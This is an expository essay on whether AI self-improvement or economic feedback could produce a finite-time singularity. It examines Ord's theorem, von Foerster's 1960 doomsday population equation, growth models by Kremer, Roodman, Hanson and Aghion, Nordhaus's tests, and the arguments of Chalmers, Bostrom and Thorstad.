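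The chip example with three months of manufacturing shows the middle of this course, where accelerating growth settles at a steady sixteenfold a year. Once the floor is reached, growth also depends on the size of the gain from each trip. If each trip added a fixed amount to A instead of multiplying it, growth would become linear. If the multiplier kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential, but there would still be no singularity.

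A forecaster who sees only the accelerating stretch could fit a hyperbola to it and calculate a date when it reaches infinity. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This eventually outpaces every exponential but has no singularity, because it is finite at every date.

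### Which quantity becomes infinite

A is supposed to stand for intelligence, but there is no agreed way to measure it numerically. Chess shows how much the choice of scale can matter. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) argues against an intelligence explosion partly on the ground that chess programs gained Elo points almost linearly for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. It calls Elo the "natural measure" of playing skill and concludes that exponential inputs produced only linear progress.

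But each additional 100 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.78, so the returns look much better when measured by those odds. Since neither scale is the true one, the chess record alone cannot show whether returns to AI research are poor.

Whether growth counts as super-exponential depends on the scale in the same way. Odds that grow as a double exponential give Elo points that grow only exponentially. Ord's theorem requires only that A have no upper limit, so its result is the same on either scale.

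Two measures of the same progress can give different answers when one has a limit and the other has none, as with percentage reliability and the average time between failures. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in every 1,000 hours, and engineers eliminate 20 of them each year. The average time between failures starts at 10 hours, rises to 12.5, 16.7, 25 and 50 over the next four years, and is infinite after the fifth. It follows an exact hyperbola with a real singularity, although the error rate has only fallen in a straight line to zero.

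Ord compares this with the edge of a black hole, where an early mathematical description had a singularity that physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates. He also doubts that rising reliability of this kind would drive generation times towards zero, since a system that works longer without a mistake does not necessarily work faster. Computational efficiency is a better candidate for driving the loop. But even with unlimited computing power, a system might still be weak at tasks that have no clear way to score its answers during training.

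### Dangerous speed without a singularity

An explosion that never reaches infinity can still be too fast for people to handle. Ord points out that AI research could become dangerous if it ran ten times faster, even with no change in the shape of the curve, because people would have much less time to study each new system and respond to it. Even the strong version of the singularity hypothesis requires only growth through many orders of magnitude, and the loop with fixed three-month steps grew by six orders of magnitude in fifteen months.

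Wiblin (2026), who interviewed Ord in July, reports that Ord thinks self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. The theorem isn't enough to support that forecast, because it rules out only infinite growth. The possible speed of finite growth depends partly on how short the loop can get, which outsiders know little about. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows.

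## Population and economic models with a finite end date

The best-known date derived from the feedback equation is Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a version of the equation with p close to 2 to almost two thousand years of population estimates, then solved it for the day on which the human population becomes infinite.

### The 1960 equation

Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off in an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in a department of electrical engineering, argued that people differ from flies because they can communicate and form coalitions. In the limit, humanity acts as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population makes a stronger coalition, which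 solves more problems and improves living conditions, so the growth rate should rise with the number of people, N:

growth rate = a₀N^(1/k)

Multiplying by N gives the number of people added each year, which is proportional to N^(1 + 1/k). This is the feedback equation with p = 1 + 1/k, and its solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^k

The data were 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The authors had discarded any estimate that looked like a copy of another. The best fit was

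- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

So p is about 2.01, and population is almost exactly inversely proportional to the time left. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. The paper gives no separate evidence for the coalition idea, and any other mechanism that made the growth rate proportional to population would have fitted equally well.

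A date .87 of the way through a year falls in mid-November. According to a *Science* news story reposted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), von Foerster looked near the centre of the range for a suitable day and found a Friday the thirteenth, which was also his birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice was a joke. The error range runs from spring 2021 to spring 2032. It covers the scatter of the data around this one curve, but not the chance that population would stop following it.

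The paper also runs the formula backwards, which puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. It treats the forward direction more seriously and claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years. By its calculation, Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300.

### How long the formula worked

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Growth rate the formula requires |
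|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% a year |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% a year |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% a year |

In 1975 the world had half a billion more people than the formula gives. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to decline around 1993. But *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the start of an evident divergence to the late 1970s.

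The difference depends on whether one compares population levels or growth rates. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7%, and this built up a surplus over the predicted population. Growth then slowed while the required rate kept rising. By 1994 the formula required 3% a year and the actual rate was about half that, but the surplus had only just run out. The figures agreed closely in the mid-1990s because the two curves were crossing, so a check of population size alone would have missed the error in the growth rate.

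### Why the loop broke

The 1960 argument relies on a feedback loop in which more people produce better technology, better technology improves living conditions, and better conditions produce more people. The last step failed because people had fewer children as they became richer and healthier. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

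*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had recommended halving it through a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady with an average family of just over two children. They expected the mechanism to be extraordinarily difficult to set up, and mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as possible means. Most of the fall happened without it. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) reports that the decline has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and attributes it to modern life, which makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive.

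Demographers objected soon after publication that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This minimum generation time, like any fixed delay in the feedback loop, removes the singularity and keeps the population finite. But it would hardly have changed the forecast, because the formula's doubling time stays above nine months until the middle of 2025. Falling birth rates stopped the acceleration half a century before this limit would have.

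The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but world population kept up with the formula for three more decades.

### Was it a forecast at all?

As the date approached, *Science* published a commentary by the economist Javier Birchenall. Slashdot quotes it as calling the equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances". Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, objected that Birchenall had missed the joke. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) argues that von Foerster never expected the population to become infinite. In his reading, von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolation fails in systems that regulate themselves, and that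 people should act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

Rocha is right about the infinity, because the paper's subtitle makes the date conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia", and its last page discusses how to prevent that. But the paper takes continued acceleration seriously. It concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and it warns that the gap between births and deaths is widening by the minute. The authors wrongly expected the acceleration to continue unless somebody deliberately stopped it.

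The physicist Victor Yakovenko, who organised a conference in Vienna for the date itself, thinks the hyperbola was real but misdated. If one plots 1/N instead of N, a hyperbola becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds such a line from about 1700 to 2000, which would reach zero in 2030. Before 1700 the line is about a quarter as steep, and after 2000 the data bend away from it. The subtitle's "last two millenia" were therefore not a single growth regime, and a fit with an error of only 7% had hidden a large break around the start of the Industrial Revolution.

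Yakovenko then replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a decline. The peak has the same date as the singularity because the new formula adds a constant under a square root, which keeps 1/N above zero but leaves its lowest point where the straight line would have hit zero. World population is already around 8.3 billion, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026), but Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the United Nations'.

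### Kremer's model of ideas and people

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the feedback loop between population and technology. His model rests on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone benefits from all of them.

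In the simplest version, output depends on technology A and population N, with a fixed amount of land:

output = A × N^α, with α below 1

Because land is fixed, output per person, A × N^(α−1), falls as population grows. Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population rises until output per person is down to a subsistence level, y. This gives

N = (A/y)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 1/2, for example, technology that is 1% better supports about 2% more people. The equation for ideas is

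dA/dt = gNA

where g measures how inventive each person is. Technology therefore grows at the rate gN. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

dN/dt = (g/(1−α)) × N²

This is again the feedback equation with p = 2. A stock of shared ideas replaces the coalition, and better technology leads to more people under Malthus's assumption.

Kremer reports that over most of history the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Equitable Growth hosts a paper that lists some of his population figures, which show how rough the proportion is. The last column below gives the implied value of g/(1−α) for each period, as the yearly growth rate per billion people. If the law were exact, this value would be the same in every row.

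| Period | Population | Average growth a year | Growth rate per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 million | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 million | 0.12% | 1.4% |
| 1–1000 | 170 to 265 million | 0.04% | 0.21% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 million | 0.09% | 0.28% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 million | 0.21% | 0.39% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million to 1.2 billion | 0.51% | 0.56% |
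| 1850–1900 | 1.2 to 1.8 billion | 0.81% | 0.56% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 to 2.5 billion | 0.66% | 0.31% |

The growth rate clearly rises with population, which no exponential could match. But the supposed constant varies twelvefold, and population grew more slowly in the first millennium AD than in the millennium before, despite starting with more than three times as many people. Plagues, collapsing empires and bad data may explain some of this.

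Kremer's other test compares regions instead of using the time series. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea cut the land bridges between several inhabited regions. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* treats this as a natural experiment. If people produce ideas, the regions with the most room for people should have advanced furthest by the time Europeans reconnected them.

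Among regions long isolated from one another, the larger ones broadly had denser populations by about 1500. Kremer's figures for that time give the Old World almost 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Tasmania, which is smaller still, had some of the simplest technology recorded, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This is better evidence than a fitted curve because it compares societies that could not learn from one another. But there are only five regions, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. The ranking supports the claim that more people produce more technology, but it does not establish that the exponent p is 2, or even that it is above 1.

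### From people to world output

Population stopped following the hyperbola, but economic output might still follow one, because people who have fewer children can still produce more. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, fits a power law to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BC to 2019.

Earlier models produced a single smooth curve. Roodman added random shocks at every moment, so one run might have had its industrial revolution by 3000 BC and another might still not have had one by AD 5000. He hoped the randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but in the fitted model it was almost certain. When the model starts from 10,000 BC, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 1527. When it starts from actual output in 2019, the median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years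 either way.

That range allows for random shocks and imprecision in the fit but, as Roodman says, not for uncertainty about whether the model has the right structure. He tested the structure by fitting the model to the data up to each date and comparing the next figure with the model's forecasts. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also unusually high. All four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the results would be scattered evenly, without long runs on one side. The model's central curve reaches $500 trillion, in 1990 dollars, in 2037. To get there from the 2019 level, output would have to grow by about 11% a year, but it grew by less than 4% a year between 2000 and 2019.

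The predicted date depends heavily on the choice of data. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits world output from AD 1 to 1973 to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. The curve closely matches actual output in 1973 but gives about $560 trillion for 2000, some fifteen times the real figure. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and output. They interpret the slowdown in population growth since 1970 as the start of a transition to a new regime, which would smooth out the singularity and keep the values finite.

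Roodman does not expect infinite output either. In the abstract of his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he notes that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources that growth can use up. Explosion can then lead to implosion. He takes the fit as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, a more modest and better supported conclusion than a predicted date.

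### Successive growth modes and the ancient data

Roodman's forecasting errors follow a pattern in which growth first jumps above the curve and then settles below it. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes growth in a way that fits this pattern better. Hanson divides history into hunting, farming and industry modes. Growth is roughly exponential within each mode and accelerates when one mode replaces another. Output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.

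This model doesn't imply a singularity, because each mode has a fixed doubling time, but another switch might follow. If it were as large as the earlier ones, it would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought that history weakly suggested such a change within a century. The evidence is weak because the pattern consists of two switches and doesn't reveal what would cause another. Still, the long record fits two quite different futures. A forecaster who believes in a single hyperbola expects growth to have been speeding up for decades already, while one who believes in modes expects steady growth until a new mode begins.

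Better ancient data might decide between them, but the existing data are poor. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BC is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard estimate of subsistence income. The next figure comes 5,000 years later. Before 1800, the output series is mostly rescaled population data, so it provides little independent support for the population models.

DeLong (1998), in *Estimating World GDP*, took the population figures from Kremer. One of his two methods estimated incomes before 1820 by assuming a constant relationship between population growth and income per person. Any acceleration in that population series therefore carries over into the output series by construction. Hanson relied mainly on DeLong's numbers. Kremer drew on earlier compilations, including one by McEvedy and Jones, who said they hadn't just pulled their numbers out of the sky, or at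 least "not often." When such series agree, it is partly because they share sources. The paper that Equitable Growth hosts similarly notes that agreement among population estimates does not make them correct.

These doubts do not change the broad fact that growth has accelerated. Growth of even 1% a year since 10,000 BC would have multiplied the population by more than 10^50, so early growth must have been far slower than modern growth. But the shape of the curve in between is uncertain, and the date of a singularity depends on it.

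### Labour that can be built

For the last 150 years, income per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly constant rate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes both this steady growth and the earlier acceleration to whether extra output increased the population. For most of the past 10,000 years, extra output led to more people as well as more tools and ideas. After birth rates fell, extra output still paid for machines, but it no longer raised the number of workers and inventors. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that, if ideas get harder to find, steady growth already requires a rising population. Super-exponential growth requires a population that rises with output.

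The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, suggests that AI could restore the missing step by turning money into researchers, which could bring the singularity back. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, so investment cannot quickly produce a million more. If AI systems could do the same work, a company could add researchers by buying computers.

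A small model shows how much this changes. Let K be the stock of machines, including the computers that run AI workers, and suppose that these can do every job. Output is then A × K. If a fixed share s of it goes into building more machines,

dK/dt = sAK

With fixed technology this is ordinary exponential growth. But the AI workers also do research. Let λ again measure how research output rises with labour, and β how fast ideas get harder to find:

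dA/dt = cK^λ × A^(1−β)

In the long run A rises in proportion to K^(λ/(1+β)). Putting this into the first equation gives a growth exponent of

p = 1 + λ/(1+β)

This is above 1 for any positive λ, however quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1 and β is 3, p is 1.25. A resource in fixed supply, such as land, makes the condition stricter. If doubling that resource multiplies output by 2^θ, and machines have the remaining share, 1 − θ, then p is above 1 only if λ/β is greater than θ. This threshold is still much lower than the one for AI systems that improve only their own software, where λ/β must exceed 1. It is lower because the research workforce in this model grows through investment as well as through better ideas.

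Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analyze several such models in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In some of them, growth becomes infinite at a finite date once capital can do all the work of producing ideas. Under stronger assumptions, this happens even before capital can do all of that work. They also show that growth stays finite if production needs a task that machines cannot do and that nothing else can replace. That task eventually holds back the whole economy, however cheap everything else becomes.

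Most economists who take the idea seriously consider a less extreme outcome. Davidson defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, enough to double it in about two years and eight months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu use a similar threshold, growth about ten times as fast as today's, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They argue that a workforce that investment can enlarge would bring back increasing returns, because doubling the workers and machines doubles output even without new ideas, and the larger workforce also finds more ideas. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and find most unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

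That conclusion depends mostly on whether AI workers can replace people in nearly every task. The mathematics shows what happens if they can, but we can't predict from the history of population whether they will.

### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that such a replacement was under way. His *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) treats this as a question of substitution, namely whether businesses and consumers spend a larger or smaller share of their money on computing when its price falls.

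Whether improvements in computing accelerate overall growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. If the price of computing halves relative to everything else, spending on computing rises by 41% relative to other spending when the elasticity is 1.5, and falls by 29% when it is 0.5. In the first case, the fast-improving part of the economy becomes a growing share of the whole, and overall growth accelerates. In the second, the slow-improving parts make up most of the economy over time, and the gains from computing matter less and less.

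Nordhaus tested for several trends that should appear as an economy approaches a singularity. Productivity growth should rise, capital should take a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in capital were both rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still be on the order of a century away.

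These tests could have come out the other way, and they are evidence against the view that ordinary computers were already tipping the economy into runaway growth. They are much weaker evidence about AI that can do whole jobs. Nordhaus's extrapolation assumes that the ease of substitution is stable, but that ease depends on what computers can do. A payroll program does some of a clerk's tasks, but firms still need the clerk for the rest. A system that could do all of the clerk's work would be a far closer substitute, and data from before it existed could not show this. His model also takes the pace of technological progress as given, which leaves out the feedback from output to research that is central to the models of Aghion and his co-authors.

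The same argument also removes a source of evidence for the singularity hypothesis. If economic data from before full automation are a poor guide to what comes after it, then so is a long historical acceleration. The case for an economic explosion then has to rest on what AI systems can do and how quickly firms can build more of them.

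## The philosophical argument and the objections to its premises

Philosophers have defended the singularity hypothesis without fitting any curve to past growth, by asking what a sufficiently intelligent machine could do. Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose a premise to reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument is then short:

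1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every step also has the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban on the research, or a machine's refusal to build its successor. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are refusal and deliberate prevention. But when he discussed this at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff doubted that the US government would stop the research, because a foreign power might then develop such systems first.

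### The first two premises

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as a person. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should be able to do the same faster.

In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, even if this happens on only one planet in a trillion. Evolution's success on Earth is therefore weak evidence that producing intelligence is easy. Progress in machine learning since 2010 is better evidence for the premise than either argument. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach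 human intelligence.

The case for the second premise is that people will probably create AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Not every method is extendible. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Making a brain simulation more accurate would only make it more like the original brain. But programmers can usually improve a program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer. The method doesn't have to be extendible forever, since the step from AI to AI+ may be small. Anyone who denies the premise would have to believe that human intelligence happens to lie at or near a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what humans can build.

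### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is that slightly superhuman machines will lead to AI++, machines as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above mice. Chalmers supports it with a chain of machines, each of which designs a successor more intelligent by at least a fixed ratio. After enough steps, the chain reaches AI++.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink at every step and approach a limit. Chalmers replied that the definition of the chain rules this out by setting a minimum size for each step. The definition does not guarantee that such a chain will exist, so Chalmers relies on the proportionality thesis, which holds that any gain in intelligence brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

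The argument depends heavily on this thesis, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, and that multiplying a designer's intelligence by x multiplies the intelligence of the best system it can design by x^q. If q is 1, the intelligence of that system grows in proportion to the designer's, as the thesis claims. If q is above 1, it grows more than proportionally, which is more than the thesis requires. If q is below 1, it grows less than proportionally, and the thesis fails.

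| q | Gain that follows a 10% gain | Generations to reach 100 times human intelligence | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.1% | 19 | None |
| 1 | 10% | 49 | None |
| 0.99 | 9.9% | 66 | About 13,800 times |
| 0.9 | 9% | Never | 2.6 times |

If the thesis fails very slightly, there is a ceiling, but it is so high that AI++ might still lie below it. But if a 10% gain leads to a 9% gain, and the gains keep shrinking in the same proportion, no machine ever reaches three times human intelligence. Supporting the third premise would require evidence that distinguishes between these cases over dozens of generations.

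The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If it holds exactly and every generation takes equally long, growth is only exponential. Forty-nine generations would take about four years at one a month, but 49 years at one a year. Even with q above 1, Ord's theorem rules out a finite-time singularity unless the generation times shrink fast enough. Chalmers bases "soon after" on a separate assumption, that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

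His only evidence for the thesis itself is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The comparison also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but could not have designed a computer. And Turing's machines could not design anything, so the example doesn't show a designer passing on greater design ability.

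These criticisms are right. A parody of Good's argument, which a teacher put to Chalmers at Berkeley, shows the gap. A "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects one, and one obvious reason is that a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. Chalmers suggests that AI may be different because AI designers need not work within the limits of the human brain. Escaping those limits would remove one cause of diminishing returns, but there could be others.

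Chalmers can also weaken the thesis, because his argument needs it to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++. This is much easier to believe than a law that holds for every possible mind. Still, he argues for the first two premises and largely assumes the third. He later wrote that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was disappointed none of the commentators had focused on it.

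### Doing without "intelligence"

Some critics reject the argument at an earlier step because they doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing. Chalmers replies that the argument works for any ability G, such as programming, if systems with more G can create systems with proportionately more G. People would care about the resulting explosion if more G also meant more of some other ability H, such as scientific reasoning.

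Thorstad accepts much of this reply. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for the podcast Into AI Safety (*Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*), he said that if performance on a hundred different reasoning tests rose far beyond the human level, being told that this isn't really intelligence would not be very reassuring.

But the reply adds the assumption that G and H rise together. Chalmers only suspects that enough abilities will rise with G to make the explosion interesting. For example, better programmers might build better programmers without getting better at ending wars.

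### Bostrom's recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a continuous process instead of a chain of machines. In Thorstad's summary, its central formula is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, measured as the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit.

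To see how the formula works, let I be the system's intelligence, and set it to 1 at the moment when the system contributes as much to its own design as the humans do. Human effort stays constant from then on, while the system's effort rises in proportion to I. The equation is then

dI/dt = k(1 + I)/R

where R is recalcitrance, which also starts at 1. Choose k so that human effort alone would at first raise intelligence by 3.9% a month, enough to double it in 18 months if that rate continued.

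| Recalcitrance | First doubling | 1,000-fold growth | Infinite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months | At 18 months |
| Constant (R = 1) | 10.5 months | 13.5 years | Never |
| Rises with intelligence (R = I) | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years | Never |

The first row reproduces the figures that Thorstad quotes from Bostrom. Once I is large, human effort hardly matters, and the three rows approach the feedback equation with growth exponents of 2, 1 and 0. The first doublings are similar in all three rows, but later growth depends almost entirely on recalcitrance.

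Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are that engineers could simplify a brain emulation once they had one, train a system on far more text, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these three plausible but sees no reason to think such gains would be large and lasting enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The other two reasons are that a single software insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system might turn its general reasoning ability to improving itself. Thorstad regards both as restatements of the hypothesis.

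Bostrom appeals to history to support the claim that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. If the capacity of computer systems doubled every 18 months under constant effort, each unit of improvement must have become easier in proportion to capacity. Thorstad answers that effort was not constant. The research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

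Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been increasing, but this does not follow from Bostrom's definition. Bostrom counts the effort per unit of improvement, whereas the eighteenfold rise is in the effort per doubling. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors added by each doubling grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. The effort per added transistor therefore fell more than 150,000-fold. Bostrom's premise about constant effort was wrong, but correcting it only makes recalcitrance fall somewhat more slowly than 1/I. Thorstad also argues that transistor counts are a poor measure of intelligence, which is a better reason to reject Bostrom's inference.

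### The burden of proof

Thorstad's general case against the hypothesis has five parts. It begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low prior probability, meaning that it is implausible before anyone considers the specific evidence for it. He thinks the claim that growth will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude is extraordinary, so its defenders need more than a few suggestive considerations.

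In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) agree that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption. They write that friction in finite natural systems usually turns such growth into an S-curve long before it could reach infinity. But they add that nobody knows where the friction will set in when AI automates AI research.

A commenter on Riley Harris's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would convince Thorstad. One possible answer is a long series of measurements in which AI systems do more and more of the research and each round of improvement takes less time than the last. This seems reasonable to require before believing in AI++, but it is too much to require before believing that AI progress might become several times faster for a few years, because technologies often have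 short periods of very rapid progress.

Chalmers argues that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it. That may be true, but it gives no reason to believe the hypothesis.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad argues that ideas become harder to find as research proceeds, and compares this to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. AI researchers might cope better than people with the growing amount of knowledge that each new discovery requires. But Thorstad argues that discoveries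 get harder mainly because the easy ones have already been made, and AI researchers would face the same problem.

Growth can still accelerate if the number of researchers rises faster than the difficulty of research. Thorstad's figure for chips, an eighteenfold rise in difficulty over 43 years, means that each doubling of capacity took about 14% more effort than the one before. Better chips did not themselves add human researchers, but if the researchers were AI systems running on those chips, each doubling of capacity would also double the workforce. The next doubling would then need about 14% more effort but have twice the workforce, so it would take about 57% as long as the one before.

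This calculation assumes that AI systems do all the work and that twice as many researchers produce twice as much. It still shows that evidence of diminishing returns alone does not refute the hypothesis. Critics also need to show that returns diminish faster than the workforce grows, which requires numerical estimates specific to AI research.

Another commenter on Harris's summary cited the economic models in which investment enlarges the AI workforce. Someone replied that Thorstad's paper is about a technological singularity, not an economic one. The two are hard to separate if the extra output pays for more AI researchers. But the objection has some merit, because an economy can grow enormously by using many machines of roughly human intelligence, whereas the strong version of the hypothesis requires far more intelligent ones.

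### Bottlenecks

If engineers make nine-tenths of a program's running time almost disappear but cannot speed up the rest, the program becomes at most ten times faster, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Thorstad, following Aghion and his co-authors, expects a similar limit on AI research. The research depends on mining materials, building factories and generating power, and a single slow step can delay everything else.

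The commenters on Harris's summary reply that a shortage of one input is often less serious than it looks, because researchers can replace it with another. If they run out of data, they can look for algorithms that learn from less, or use more computing power to generate new data. Substitution does not help with a step that has to happen, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. How much such steps slow AI research is an empirical question.

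Bottlenecks are a much better objection to the strong version than to the weak one, because a tenfold speed-up that went no further would still satisfy the weak version.

### Physical limits

The fourth objection is that growth eventually reaches physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, according to Thorstad. Packing more of them into the same area takes more power than a chip can safely carry, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He cites forecasters who expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it has already ended.

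Both sides agree that limits exist, but the objection works only if they are close. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper bound of intelligence. Even if one technology reaches its limit, others may keep improving. Genewein and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year, which does not require smaller transistors.

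Even if intelligence had a limit, speed and numbers could still increase. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of scientists on the Manhattan Project did in five years. It might be no more intelligent than they were, but he thinks it would be about as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs.

Chalmers's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", and he counts shortages of energy and money as defeaters. An intelligence explosion that stopped partway for lack of electricity would therefore not refute his argument. This qualification makes his conclusion easier to defend but less useful as a prediction, and he admits that most feedback loops in nature end for lack of resources.

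### More hardware than intelligence

The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, an increase of about 33 million times, or 25 doublings in 50 years. Thorstad argues that this growth poses a problem for defenders of the hypothesis. If intelligence rises in proportion to hardware, computers became 33 million times more intelligent over that period without acquiring godlike powers, so defenders must explain what "intelligence" means and why it would bring such powers. If intelligence rises more slowly than hardware, even exponential growth in intelligence requires hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

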